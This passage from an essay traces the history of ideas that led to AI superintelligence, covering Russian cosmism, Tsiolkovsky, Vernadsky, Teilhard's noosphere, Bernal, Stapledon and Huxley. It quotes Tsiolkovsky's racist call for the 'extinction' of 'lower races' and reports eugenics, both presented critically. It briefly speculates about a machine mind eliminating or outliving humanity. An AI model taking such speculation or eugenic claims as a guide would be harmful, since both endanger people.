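The film comparison may show that the universe causes people's wishes, but something can cause wishes without having any. Tsiolkovsky also deduced that the happy planets exist, but nobody has observed one. He asked why people had found no trace of such powerful beings, a question physicists now call the Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi, who raised it in 1950. Tsiolkovsky suggested that scientists had dismissed the evidence out of prejudice, and that most people would take visitors for supernatural beings and become fanatics. He also said he had twice witnessed unknown intelligent forces at work.

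Hagemeister compares this last claim to Blavatsky's messages from her Masters. The influence of Theosophy on Tsiolkovsky is well supported, because Kaluga was one of the main Theosophical centres in Russia and a publisher there had issued the movement's books since 1905. Du Prel may also have influenced his ideas about life on other worlds.

Tsiolkovsky's higher beings resemble humans, "only more perfect", and govern themselves through elected councils, with a president for each planet, each solar system, and so on up to the Milky Way. He did not imagine a single planetary or galactic brain. Hagemeister also attributes to him the idea of a later stage in which humanity gives up its body and turns into radiation, "immortal in time and infinite in space". This is much closer to a cosmic mind, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from conversations that his friend Aleksandr Chizhevsky,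 a biophysicist, wrote down. They first appeared in print in 1977, more than forty years after Tsiolkovsky's death, and the fuller version published in 1999 differs substantially from the first.

### The removal of the imperfect

Tsiolkovsky's kind universe depends on getting rid of a great many living things. He compared the higher beings who do this to gardeners weeding a vegetable plot, and he wanted people to do it too.

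Tsiolkovsky's reason was the self-interest of atoms. He held that any atom may one day end up in any sort of body, so as long as suffering bodies exist anywhere, every atom risks becoming part of one. It is therefore in every atom's interest that no such bodies exist. According to Hagemeister, Tsiolkovsky planned to eliminate all animals, most plants, and people he considered physically or morally defective. In his 1928 booklet *Love for Oneself*, he called for a battle against the procreation of defective people and animals. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he wrote that "reproduction of the imperfect should be stopped" and remarked that there are many ways to do it.

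He also applied the idea to races. In an essay he finished in 1918, he wrote that he did not want to live the life of "a negro or an Indian", and that the good of any atom, even one in a Papuan, "requires the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity". He said that higher beings would remove imperfect life painlessly, and for human beings he mostly had in mind control over who could have children, but he was still proposing, on racist grounds, that whole peoples should disappear.

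Eugenics was fashionable in Western Europe and the United States at the time, which helps explain where Tsiolkovsky found the idea. His own philosophy removed the usual objections to it. If atoms are the real subjects of experience and a person is only a temporary arrangement of them, then ending a person, or a people, harms nobody as long as the atoms fare better in their next arrangement. He was also used to treating present suffering as negligible. In *The Will of the Universe*, he likened the pain of planets such as the Earth to one second of agony in a long and happy life.

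Tsiolkovsky imagined advanced minds eliminating lesser ones, which resembles a common fear about superintelligence. He welcomed this because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater kindness. Much of the current debate about AI risk is about whether that assumption is safe.

### Followers in the 1920s

After the revolution of 1917, many Russians expected science to change everything, and some thought it would abolish death. The best-known group, the Biocosmists, were anarchists and poets who came together around 1920 to demand immortality. They ran two short-lived journals, largely filled with poems against death. When Lenin died in 1924, they announced a programme to resurrect him, but the group broke up soon afterwards.

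*The Russian Cosmists* (Young 2012) discusses the Biocosmists in a chapter on Fedorov's twentieth-century followers. Siddiqi is more careful, saying that their claims echoed Fedorov's but that, among those who campaigned for immortality in the 1920s, only a small circle of declared disciples explicitly named him as an influence. The disciples included Aleksandr Gorsky, a poet and musicologist who published a small book about Fedorov late in the decade. The novelist Maksim Gorky also admired Fedorov and once repeated one of his aphorisms to the Soviet head of state, but Gorky doubted that immortality was possible.

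Some later writers described this scattered interest as an organisation. Hagemeister cites a 2009 biography which says that Tsiolkovsky joined a Biocosmist group with the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, known for his theory of the noosphere, and the Bolshevik engineer Leonid Krasin. According to Hagemeister, no such group existed.

### How the label appeared

The phrase "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print in 1970, in an encyclopedia article on Vernadsky. That year the young scholar Nikolai Gavryushin gave a talk called "From the History of Russian Cosmism" at the annual Tsiolkovsky conference in Kaluga. In the late 1970s the literary scholar Svetlana Semenova and a few others began publishing articles about Fedorov and took over the term. In 1993 Semenova and her daughter, Anastasia Gacheva, published an anthology that presented seventeen thinkers as a single tradition.

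Siddiqi and Hagemeister both argue that this tradition was largely a late Soviet invention. The main test of their claim is the supposed link between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky, since a teacher and his pupil would be evidence of an earlier movement. In *Cosmism* (2021), an entry in the online encyclopedia Filosofia, the literary theorist Mikhail Epstein writes that Tsiolkovsky considered himself Fedorov's disciple. Epstein cites no document, and the documents Siddiqi found suggest otherwise.

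Tsiolkovsky lived in Moscow as a teenager, from 1873 to 1876, and used the library where Fedorov worked. In his autobiography, as published in 1939 after his death, he "met" an employee there who turned out to be the famous ascetic. Siddiqi checked the pencilled manuscript and found that Tsiolkovsky wrote only that he "noticed" the man, and strongly implied that they never spoke. The published version also had other details missing from the manuscript. Siddiqi found no other mention of Fedorov in Tsiolkovsky's writings. In 1940, an early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well reported that, according to his family, Tsiolkovsky had learned about Fedorov's ideas from magazine articles as an adult. The story that Fedorov had pointed him towards space probably began with a 1971 article.

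In 1911 Tsiolkovsky traced his interest in rockets to the novelist Jules Verne, who he said had planted "the first seeds of the idea".

Hagemeister points out that the teachings also conflict. Fedorov thought death was the great enemy, while Tsiolkovsky thought it was an illusion. Fedorov wanted to resurrect every individual, including Papuans, whom Tsiolkovsky wanted to see die out. Both thought humanity should master nature and leave the Earth, but many readers of Jules Verne also believed this.

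Vernadsky is usually counted as the third major cosmist, but Siddiqi concludes that he probably never heard of Fedorov. The engineers who built the Soviet space programme constantly praised Tsiolkovsky, but for his mathematics. Siddiqi found no sign that they knew about his idea of happy atoms. Hundreds of memoirs about the programme came out in the 1990s, when writers could criticise the Soviet state freely, and he says that none contains a hint of mystical inspiration.

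Siddiqi had earlier given cosmism a larger role. The abstract of his *Imagining the Cosmos* (2008) names "the mystical occult tradition of Cosmism" as one of two sources of the Russian cause of space exploration. In 2016 he still thought that mystical ideas had accompanied the Soviet programme, but he did not think they had inspired it.

### Can shared themes make a tradition?

Semenova came to Fedorov in 1972 from the French existentialists, who had taught her that human life is absurd because it ends in death. Fedorov proposed to abolish death. In Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana*, Epstein quotes the principle by which she and Gacheva chose their seventeen thinkers. Under this principle, which they called "active evolution", humanity should take "the steering wheel of evolution in its own hands", guided by reason and morality, and change its own nature as well as the world. Young accepts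 that hardly anyone before the anthology had grouped religious philosophers such as Nikolai Berdyaev and Sergei Bulgakov with scientists such as Vernadsky, but he is persuaded that their common theme justifies the grouping despite their differences.

Hagemeister has denied that Russian cosmism ever existed. Medzibrodszky quotes his remark that the supposed cosmists had no "living tradition" and did not build on one another's ideas. Gavryushin, whose talk had helped to launch the term, recorded the remark in a 1993 article that asked whether Russian cosmism had existed at all. The subject provokes strong feelings. One Russian philosopher complained that Hagemeister, after hearing at Kaluga that Tsiolkovsky's philosophy was relevant to the present, left town late at night without saying goodbye to anyone.

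Part of Hagemeister's concern is political. He and Siddiqi both describe how Russian nationalists took up cosmism after 1991 as proof of a special national mission. Aleksandrov, in *The Concept of Russian Cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, calls Hagemeister's treatment excessively political and observes that the leading cosmists had no common programme and often held opposite political views. This is a fair defence of the individual thinkers, but it does little to show that they were a movement.

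A label can be valid even if the people it covers never used it, as with "medieval". But "active evolution" is too broad to define a specifically Russian school. Many British and American writers of the same period also wanted humanity to direct its own evolution, and Semenova herself saw a kindred thinker in Teilhard. Medzibrodszky also complains that Young begins his book by putting off a definition, hoping that one will emerge from his chapters on individual cosmists, so he has to choose the cosmists before he has defined the term.

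Hagemeister's remark goes too far if he meant it to cover all seventeen. Fedorov had disciples, and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov used to visit him at the library. Even Prince Evgeny Trubetskoy, who disputed with one of those disciples about how much Solovyov owed to Fedorov, acknowledged some influence, strongest in the 1890s. Bulgakov published an article about Fedorov in 1908, and Berdyaev wrote about him too. By the four grades of evidence, the religious side of the canon has citations and personal contact. The link between Fedorov and the scientists is mostly resemblance, with perhaps some shared ancestry in Russian Orthodoxy, which teaches that humanity and all creation can come to share in the life of God. The anthology combined a small group of connected religious thinkers with several scientists who had worked largely without them.

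### What a link to AI would require

Anyone who traces ideas about AI to the cosmists has to say which cosmists, because "cosmism" as a whole had not yet taken shape when the early writers on machine intelligence were working. Von Neumann died in 1957, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. If either man drew on cosmist ideas, they must have come from Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky directly, or through an intermediary whom a historian could name.

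Few readers could have followed such a route. The first volume of Fedorov's book had a print run of 480 copies, and the fullest English translation, which is still only a selection, dates from 1990. Tsiolkovsky's philosophical booklets had become rare by the time publishers began to reissue them in the mid-1980s. Later writers had easier access. An AI researcher such as Ben Goertzel, who calls his own outlook cosmism, could have learned about the tradition after Semenova and her colleagues had assembled it. Any such influence would have come partly from Soviet intellectuals of the 1970s and 1980s.

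To count as a source of ideas about machine superintelligence, the cosmists must also have passed on a relevant idea. A writer who cites Tsiolkovsky on space travel may know nothing of his philosophy, as was apparently true of the Soviet engineers. Hagemeister says that Tsiolkovsky's vision of radiant humanity is "resurfacing" in *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but he offers no evidence that Moravec had read Tsiolkovsky. Neither Fedorov's idea of a debt to the dead nor Tsiolkovsky's belief in sentient atoms gives a reason to expect machines to outthink people.

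Computers eventually became part of Fedorov's project. Semenova argued that photography, video and digital technology were unintended steps towards resurrection, because they preserve more and more of what people were. She was interested in computers mainly because they could store information about the dead.

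## What is the noosphere?

The noosphere is the layer of human thought around the Earth, named from the Greek *noos*, "mind", on the model of "atmosphere" and "biosphere". The geochemist Vernadsky, whom later writers counted among the Russian cosmists, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin made the word famous. They exchanged ideas in Paris in the 1920s, but Vernadsky used the word for a change in the chemistry of the planet's surface, which he explained without God, while Teilhard used it for a stage in the universe's movement towards God.

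### Who used the word first?

The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess introduced the term "biosphere" in 1875 for the part of the Earth where things live. Vernadsky was developing the idea into a theory when he came to Paris in 1922 to lecture on geochemistry at the Sorbonne, and Teilhard went to hear him. Teilhard's friend Édouard Le Roy, a mathematician and philosopher, shared his admiration for Bergson. Together they proposed that the biosphere was growing a further, thinking layer.

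Writers date the word "noosphere" differently, partly because they mean different things by "first". The philosopher Clément Vidal's *What is the Noosphere?* (2021) traces the earliest written use to an unpublished essay that Teilhard dated 6 May 1923, and the earliest printed use to a 1928 book by Le Roy, based on a 1926 lecture. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) puts Le Roy's printed use in 1927. *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept* (Oldfield and Shaw, 2006) credits Le Roy with the first use of any kind. The historian David Christian, answering Edge's *What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known?* (2017), writes that the word emerged in 1924 from conversations among Teilhard, Le Roy and Vernadsky.

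Le Roy was the first to use the word "noosphere" in print, but Teilhard used it earlier if the date on the manuscript is right. Le Roy said he had worked out the idea with Teilhard, so they probably deserve joint credit. Vernadsky wrote that he learned of the concept from Le Roy's lectures in 1927.

Vernadsky could borrow the word "noosphere" without Teilhard's theory because he had already described humanity and its collective mind as a new "geological force" in a Paris lecture in 1925. *The concepts of the noosphere*, a Russian article on the reception of both theories, disputes the claim that Teilhard's idea influenced Vernadsky's, and the lecture supports the article's position.

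### Vernadsky's geological force

Vernadsky wanted to know what life does to rocks, water and air. He preferred the term "living matter", meaning all the organisms on Earth at one time, because he thought religion and philosophy had made the word "life" imprecise. In his account, plants capture sunlight and store it as chemical energy, which organisms then use to move elements around the planet. *Vladimir Vernadsky and the Co-evolution of the Biosphere, the Noosphere* (Grinevald and Rispoli, 2018) gives ozone as an example. Living things released oxygen, some of which became ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone absorbs radiation that would otherwise destroy life at the surface, so living things made it possible for more life to exist.

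People move elements too, and science has made them very good at it. Vernadsky's examples included aluminium, which hardly ever occurs in nature as a pure metal but is now produced in bulk by factories. He attributed such changes to what he called "cultural biogeochemical energy". As Oldfield and Shaw explain, he thought this energy grows with the mental development of organisms in general, but that only scientific reasoning can turn the biosphere into the noosphere. He compared the change to the first appearance of green forests.

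Grinevald and Rispoli describe this noosphere as a material system connecting people, their technology and the planet. It has no mind of its own, and they contrast it with the "super-mind" in Le Roy and Teilhard. Geologists can look for its effects. For example, Vidal points out that people and machines now move more rock and sediment each year than all natural processes do.

It is less clear whether Vernadsky's theory is teleological. In 1938 he wrote that science's reshaping of the biosphere was "not an accidental phenomenon dependent on the will of humankind", but a natural process that had taken hundreds of millions of years to prepare. Yet shortly before his death in 1945, as Hitler's armies retreated, he wrote that the future "is in our hands". Oldfield and Shaw cite the historian of biology Georgy Levit, who tries to reconcile these statements. In Levit's reading, evolution has a direction,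 generally one that favours life, but no fixed final state.

Levit doubts that Vernadsky established even that evolution has a direction. There is little evidence that evolution had to produce intelligence, let alone science, and a past pattern does not establish a law of nature. Vernadsky also wrote that democratic ideals were in harmony with geological processes. This was a wartime hope, since mining under a dictatorship can alter the chemistry of the Earth's crust as thoroughly as mining under a democracy.

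Vernadsky died before he could develop the theory much further, and others have filled the gaps to suit themselves. Victoria Myznikova (2023), writing for the Environment & Society Portal, traces the word's use in Russian politics. A presidential decree of 1996 equated the noosphere with sustainable development and an age of "spiritual values", though Vernadsky's concept had nothing to do with such values. In 2012 Anton Vaino, who later became head of President Putin's administration, described a device called a "nooscope" for registering changes in the noosphere.

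### How Teilhard's planet converges

Teilhard gave a short account of his theory in *The Formation of the Noosphere* and a fuller one in his book *The Phenomenon of Man*. Church authorities did not let him publish the book, which appeared in French in 1955, a few months after he died. The biologist Peter Medawar summarized its argument in a 1961 review attacking the book, and his summary is easier to follow than the original.

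Teilhard assumed that evolution never produces anything wholly new. Since people are conscious, he reasoned, the molecules from which life began must have had some trace of consciousness. He concluded that all matter has an inside as well as the outside that physicists study. He thought that more complex things have more inner life, so a molecule has almost none, a cell has a little, and an animal with a large brain has a great deal. Tsiolkovsky also believed that matter could feel, but he focused on the atoms themselves rather than, as Teilhard did, on how they were arranged.

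Teilhard thought that consciousness had risen slowly for more than 500 million years and then changed abruptly, as water warms gradually before it boils. In his account, a small physical change in human ancestors allowed consciousness to turn back on itself, so that people not only know things but know that they know them. He called this power reflection.

Teilhard argued that reflection reversed the pattern of evolution. Earlier lineages had split and moved apart. Human groups also spread out, but they could talk, trade, intermarry and learn from one another, so they began to converge. The shape of the Earth helped, because a growing population on a globe eventually runs out of empty land. He compared the result to a star that heats up as it contracts.

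He then looked for the organs of this collective body. The first was a new kind of heredity, through which schools, libraries and laws pass on what genes cannot. The second was tools. Other animals turned their limbs into pincers, hooves or wings and could not change them back, whereas people made tools outside their bodies and kept their hands free. The third was the collective brain, made of people who think together.

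Teilhard found unemployment reassuring. Machines were putting tens of millions of people out of work, and he thought it would be "a biological absurdity" to push those people back into the industrial machine, because evolution was freeing them to think. He expected research to become the main function of humanity, with hundreds of thousands of researchers already working in teams. Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard’s Formation of the Noosphere*, a line-by-line commentary on the essay, suspects that this expectation reflected Teilhard's professional bias as a scientist. By 2018 the world had the equivalent of 8.8 million full-time researchers, only about 0.11 per cent of its population. Teilhard also said little about how people without jobs would support themselves.

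The last steps of the argument go beyond biology. Teilhard thought that humanity would become more and more unanimous, and that this could not go on for ever, since "Every cone has an apex." At the apex, humanity would be a single centred whole and would know that the Earth was going to die. He argued that people would refuse to go on working if everything they had made would vanish, so the best of it had to survive somewhere. Consciousness would therefore break out of space and time and reach a final centre.

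Teilhard called this final union of minds the Omega Point. According to Medawar's summary, Omega already exists and is at work among human minds, although it gains from each soul that joins it. Love joins the souls centre to centre, so each remains a distinct person instead of dissolving into Omega.

The argument from despair is very weak. People raise children and plant trees knowing that both will die, and even if they could not do so, their need for permanence would not make anything permanent. Medawar opens his review with several of Teilhard's aphorisms, including one that claims the best guarantee that something will happen is that it seems "vitally necessary" to us.

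The earlier claim that people would grow more unanimous does not seem to have held up so far. In 1947 Teilhard expected the two great power blocs to merge in one way or another. One of them collapsed in 1991, and the world since then has been far more connected than his but not noticeably more unanimous. Vidal thinks the vision has turned out mostly correct, which is fair for trade and communications, but people can trade and communicate without agreeing.

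### Radio, television and computers

Teilhard's remarks on technology were unusually early, since the first electronic computers had only just become public knowledge in 1947. He wrote about computers that handled hundreds of thousands of signals a second, and was probably thinking of machines like the American ENIAC, which its builders unveiled in February 1946 and which ran at 100,000 pulses a second.

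Teilhard first discussed radio and television. He wrote that they "already link us all in a sort of 'etherized' universal consciousness" and perhaps anticipated a direct connection between brains by telepathy. Vidal excuses the reference to telepathy by saying that scientists did not yet ridicule the idea, but many did. A more serious problem with comparing these networks to a brain is that signals in a brain travel in many directions, while a radio audience in 1947 could only listen.

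Computers had a narrower role in the essay. They would spare people tedious work and increase the "speed of thought", which would transform research. Vidal observes that Teilhard discussed communication networks and computers in the same paragraph without connecting the two. He came close to describing the internet but did not foresee that computers would become the network, or that they would change much besides research.

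In another passage, Teilhard seems to come close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, except that people still do the inventing. He argued that inventors no longer work alone and that "every machine comes into being as a function of every other machine". In his view, all the machines on Earth tend to form one vast mechanism that speeds up its own growth, which Vidal describes as recursive improvement. Teilhard placed the mechanism's "inventive core" in the thinking centre of the noosphere, which consists of people, and machines help them invent better machines. In Good's intelligence explosion, machines take over the inventing, so the process can leave people behind.

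### What happens to the old humanity?

Moynihan's account of Teilhard is less comforting. As a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, Teilhard watched the Moon rise over the trenches and saw the Earth's future in its dead surface. He came to believe that mind could escape this fate, but only by leaving human flesh behind long before it arrived. Some years later he wrote that the final step required the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". He compared the new form of life to a tumour that buds off from humanity, "pushing it aside and taking its place".

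Moynihan compares Teilhard's idea of the "death" of humanity with the views of present-day "accelerationists", some of whom say they would welcome machines replacing people. Both approve of something better supplanting humanity. But the successor Teilhard imagined grows out of human minds, and he expected whatever was irreplaceable in each person to survive in Omega. His idea is close to the Christian one of dying in order to rise. A person who did not believe in Omega would have much less reason to welcome humanity's death.

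In his 1947 essay, Teilhard wrote of "social totalization" and of a "vast totalitarian mechanism" that releases spiritual energy. Vidal calls this language highly problematic, although he adds that the French word can mean "in totality". Teilhard himself warned that people who combine like gear wheels become mechanical, and said that a good union works like a team or a pair of lovers, in which each person gains. But lovers choose each other and can leave, whereas Teilhard described the process of planetary union as irresistible, and it is hard to see how anyone could leave it.

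It is also unclear whom Teilhard wanted the noosphere to include. Vidal reports that the theologian John Slattery accused him in 2017 of having "unequivocally supported racist eugenic practices", and that several Teilhard scholars disputed the charge. Scholars can reasonably disagree about how far his support went, but he did call for a "nobly human form of eugenics" in *The Phenomenon of Man*. Like Tsiolkovsky, he was confident about where evolution was going, which made it easier for him to think that some people were holding it back.

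### Medawar's review and the replies

Medawar had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the immune system the year before his review came out. He thought most of *The Phenomenon of Man* was nonsense and that its author could be excused of dishonesty only because he had "taken great pains to deceive himself". The review is famous for its abuse, which is very funny, but it also contains two serious objections.

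One objection, made by Medawar, is that Teilhard used scientific words such as "energy" as metaphors while keeping the authority of their scientific meanings. Teilhard explained evolution by the growth of "radial" or psychic energy, which he distinguished from the "tangential" energy of physics. Physicists can measure energy in joules and calculate how much of one form turns into another. Nobody knows how to measure a chimpanzee's radial energy, or what would count as measuring it wrongly. The closest scientifically respectable idea Medawar could find was information, in the engineers' sense. A fertilised human egg contains more elaborate instructions than a bacterium does. But something can contain a lot of information without being conscious, as a telephone directory does.

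His other objection was that no scientific evidence supports a "privileged axis" of evolution with humanity at the top. Teilhard ranked organisms by how far their brains had developed, which put primates first, but ranking them by the range of places they can live in would put bacteria first. He set plants aside because they have no nervous system, and Medawar accused him of shuffling his feet when he came to the insects.

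Teilhard told his readers to take the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", which weakens the common defence that Medawar read a religious vision as if it were a laboratory report. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was much friendlier in a 1960 review, which appears in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023). He found luminous passages in the book and sympathised with its protest against reducing human beings to mechanism. Yet he thought it so vague that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm, and said it left its problems unsolved.

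The largest gap in the theory is the lack of a cause that would drive evolution towards complexity and consciousness. Teilhard relied on orthogenesis, the idea that lineages have a built-in tendency to develop along set lines. Biologists have since abandoned this idea. He accepted that natural selection played a part, as Medawar acknowledged, and described evolution as "groping" its way by trial and error. But trial and error explains only how organisms find solutions, not why those solutions should lead to Omega.

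Vidal accepts that orthogenesis is outdated and proposes repairing it with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, a system can control its surroundings only if it has at least as many different responses as the surroundings have relevant disturbances. A thermostat that can only switch on the heating, for example, is useless in a heatwave. As organisms evolve, they make the world more complicated for one another, so they need better models of it, and selection removes those whose models are too poor. Minds would therefore improve without any mysterious force.

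This works for some animals, such as predators and prey that must outwit each other. But many organisms avoid complexity by living inside a host or reproducing quickly, and neither requires much thought. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later gave a simpler explanation of the overall trend. Life started near the lowest possible complexity, so lineages that change at random have much more room to become complex than to become simpler. The maximum complexity of living things therefore tends to rise over time, while most organisms stay simple. This fits the fact that bacteria are still by far the most numerous living things. Gould's explanation gives no reason to expect the trend to continue to a planetary mind.

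### The Church's warning

Some Catholics also objected to Teilhard's ideas. *Science survey*, a Catholic journal article from the time of Medawar's review, took seriously his charge that Teilhard had confused the concept of evolution. It said that question should be settled before anyone looked for "theological insight or heresy" in the book. It also reported a criticism by Anthony Kenny, then a priest and later a well-known philosopher. Kenny argued that Teilhard attacked Descartes's conclusions about the mind but kept Descartes's assumptions, and so misunderstood the mind from the start.

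In June 1962, the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, issued a formal warning (*monitum*) that Teilhard's philosophical and theological works contained ambiguities and even serious errors that offended Catholic doctrine. It told bishops and the heads of seminaries and universities to protect people, especially the young, from the dangers of these works. It left aside the scientific questions and did not ban the books or list the errors.

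In Catholic teaching, God is complete without the world and created it freely, whereas Teilhard's Omega seems to gain something as souls arrive. If evolution leads to salvation by a natural process, it is unclear what role remains for sin and grace. But the Jesuit theologian Henri de Lubac defended Teilhard's faith at length in a book published the same year, and a reviewer in The Spectator (1965) described Teilhard's Christ-centred view of the universe as "entirely orthodox and profoundly Catholic".

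Teilhard's friend Pierre Charles, a fellow Jesuit, had anticipated the problem in a note to the 1947 essay. He wrote that its biology no more excluded God's final purposes than embryology excludes a first cause. This is a reasonable defence of the earlier sections, where Teilhard hardly mentions God, but it is less convincing for the end, where he brings in God because biology can't take his argument any further.

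### Is the noosphere a superintelligence?

The noosphere would probably not count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition from the 1990s, because he excluded companies and the scientific community. Together their members can do things that no individual can, but these groups are not single intellects, and they do worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed for a "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one across many general fields. A sufficiently well-organised noosphere might qualify.

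Whether the noosphere is a mind also depends on what the word refers to. The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, complained that Teilhard had not made clear whether he meant thinking people and their activity, or the environment of ideas in which they live, as fish live in water. If he meant the environment of ideas, the noosphere is not a mind of any kind.

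In *What is the Noosphere?*, Vidal tries to remove the ambiguity of "noosphere" with living systems theory, a framework from the 1970s that lists 20 functions every living system needs, ten of which process information. He finds at least 14 of the 20 in Teilhard's essay. On this basis, the word can mean either a whole planetary organism or only its information processing. Vidal finds that the planet already has an excellent timer in satellite navigation, but largely lacks a "decider", the part that receives information from all the others and controls the whole.

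The noosphere has no single decision-maker, unlike the superintelligence that people usually fear, which is a machine that compares possible actions and chooses the one that best serves its goals. People want different things, and together they often produce outcomes that none of them chose, such as an arms race. A collective like this can be very dangerous, but nobody can program its goals wrongly, because it doesn't have a single set of them.

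If everyone died, the noosphere would end, because people are its thinking parts, but a separate machine mind with its own power supply and robots could continue, and might have caused the deaths. Teilhard's theory does not allow for this, because his planetary brain could oppress people or make them conform but could not exist without them.

In *Was the Anthropocene anticipated?*, Hamilton and Grinevald (2015) dispute scientists' frequent claim that Vernadsky and Teilhard were forerunners of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity disrupts the whole Earth system. They argue that neither man had the modern concept of that system, and that both expected progress, whereas the Anthropocene involves a dangerous break. They warn against "precursitis", historians' name for the habit of finding forerunners everywhere. The same caution applies to AI, because Teilhard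 wrote about computers and a planetary brain in one essay but did not combine them into a machine that thinks for itself.

Later writers have brought the noosphere and machine superintelligence closer together. Lahoz-Beltra treats the internet and the noosphere as the same thing, and uses one symbol, Ω, for both the Omega Point and the singularity. That hides a large difference, since Teilhard's Omega unites persons and an intelligence explosion need not involve any people. Vidal is more careful. He imagines people and AI systems in a single network that takes in data from billions of sensors and perhaps becomes conscious. He also notes that machines are multiplying much faster than people, so they would probably be central to any such change. If the machines did nearly all the thinking and could keep the network running alone, it would be a machine superintelligence, even if people were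 still part of it.

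## How did ideas of cosmic mind reach writers on the singularity?

Ideas of cosmic mind reached the singularity literature mainly through British science fiction and the physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Vinge quoted in the last sentence of his 1993 essay. Teilhard's ideas spread separately through his friend Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", the physicist Frank Tipler, who redesigned the Omega Point as a computer, and *Wired* magazine, which introduced Teilhard to internet users in the 1990s. These links are much better documented than any from Blavatsky or Fedorov, but people passed on mostly words and images.

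### Bernal and Stapledon

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer who had grown up Catholic and become a Communist, published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. The title is a traditional Christian phrase for the three enemies of the soul. Bernal redefined them as physical nature, the human body, and irrational desires and fears, and asked how science might defeat each one.

Bernal proposed that after a person had lived normally for 60 to 120 years, surgeons would move the brain into a cylinder, where machines would supply it with blood and connect its nerves to new senses and limbs. Once the nerves ended in electrical connections, engineers could also wire one brain to another. The resulting group mind could outlive its members by replacing them one at a time. Bernal thought humanity might eventually become clouds of atoms that communicated by radiation, and finally perhaps nothing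 but light. Chizhevsky attributed a very similar idea of a radiant humanity to Tsiolkovsky, but Bernal cannot have read Chizhevsky's account, which was first printed six years after Bernal died.

Bernal also considered what would happen to people who kept their bodies. The altered minds might leave them the Earth and run it as a human zoo, so cleverly that the inhabitants would never notice. This is closer to present worries about superintelligence than anything in Teilhard, although Bernal's zookeepers are former human beings. Bernal was not sure he believed it all. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Ćirković's annotated bibliography on the far future of the universe, quotes his admission that "in some obscure way the total result seems unbelievable".

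Olaf Stapledon, an English philosopher and novelist, extended the group mind to the whole cosmos in *Star Maker* (1937). A man sitting on a hill at night leaves his body and travels among the stars, joining minds with the beings he meets. Whole planets learn to think as one, then galaxies, and finally the cosmos briefly wakes and sees its creator. The Star Maker is an artist who judges the universe coolly and goes on to make others. Unlike Teilhard's Omega, he makes no promise to keep every person safe. In his preface, Stapledon said he had borrowed some words and ideas from religion, and he credited Bernal's book for his artificial planets.

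Ćirković writes that Stapledon's earlier novel, *Last and First Men*, captured the imaginations of scientists including Bernal. The novel came out a year after Bernal's book, so it cannot have inspired that book.

Arthur C. Clarke found *Last and First Men* in his local library as a boy and later said that no book had influenced him more. In his novel *Childhood's End* (1953), the last human children merge into a cosmic "Overmind", and the Earth dissolves beneath them. Clarke was not religious, and he put a note at the front of the book to say that its opinions were not the author's.

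Dyson was just as open about his influences. In 1972 he gave a lecture in Bernal's honour with the same title as Bernal's book. He also said he took his best-known speculation, that an advanced civilisation would surround its star with structures to catch the light, from Stapledon. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, adds that Dyson acknowledged both men in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988). Two years later Max More, the leading Extropian, put that book on a list of works that he said embodied "extropian ideas". Every step from Bernal to the Extropians is therefore a citation, the strongest of the four grades of evidence.

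### Huxley and a word with several inventors

Huxley is the closest personal link between Teilhard and transhumanism. In 1941 Teilhard told a friend that a collection of Huxley's essays came very close to his own thinking, except that God was missing. He wrote to Huxley in 1944, and they met in Paris in 1946, when Huxley was working for UNESCO. They exchanged letters and went to conferences together. After Teilhard's death, Huxley joined the committee that arranged to publish his work.

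It is less clear how much Huxley learned from Teilhard. In his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*, Huxley wrote that they had been "pursuing parallel roads ever since we were young men in our twenties". He said he had thought of human evolution as a new phase, beyond a "critical point", since 1913, but that Teilhard had "much aided" his later attempt to define the individual's place in evolution.

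Huxley's papers largely support his claim to originality. Dunér reproduces a graph Huxley drew in 1917, on which a line labelled as general progress turns sharply upwards at a critical point. There, mental abilities start to matter more for survival than bodily ones. In the 1920s Huxley was already writing that mind was potentially present in all phenomena. He took some terms from Teilhard, including "noosphere", and Teilhard took from him the description of humanity as evolution conscious of itself.

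Huxley and Teilhard disagreed about God. Huxley called God an "erroneous hypothesis" in 1951, and the next year he rejected an article by Teilhard for a book he was editing because it was not scientific enough. Teilhard described Huxley's faith in humanity as "rather boyish". The literary scholar Andrew Pilsch argues that Huxley's transhumanism came directly from his work with Teilhard. Dunér disagrees, and her case is stronger because nearly all of its ideas appear in what Huxley wrote before he met Teilhard.

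Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism* begins with a modest version of the idea of cosmic mind. After a thousand million years of evolution, he wrote, "the universe is becoming conscious of itself", though so far only in a few human beings. Fedorov had written something similar half a century earlier. Huxley drew the practical conclusion that humanity was now "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", and could not refuse the job.

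His programme for the new director was mild. He wanted better education, less ugly towns, slower population growth and lessons in reaching "spiritual peace", which he thought people might learn as they learn tennis. He and Teilhard both supported eugenics elsewhere, and the essay's call for "quality of people" partly reflects that. The essay doesn't mention thinking machines, and its description of "man remaining man" is hard to reconcile with a forecast that machines will overtake humanity.

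Huxley was not the first to use the word "transhumanism" either. The earliest use in his papers is a private note of 11 February 1951, which Dunér found. Huxley had come across "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and asked himself, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He used the word in public that April, in a lecture in Washington. Writers have often credited him with coining it in 1927, because a revised edition of a book he had published that year came out in 1957.

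Others had used it before him:

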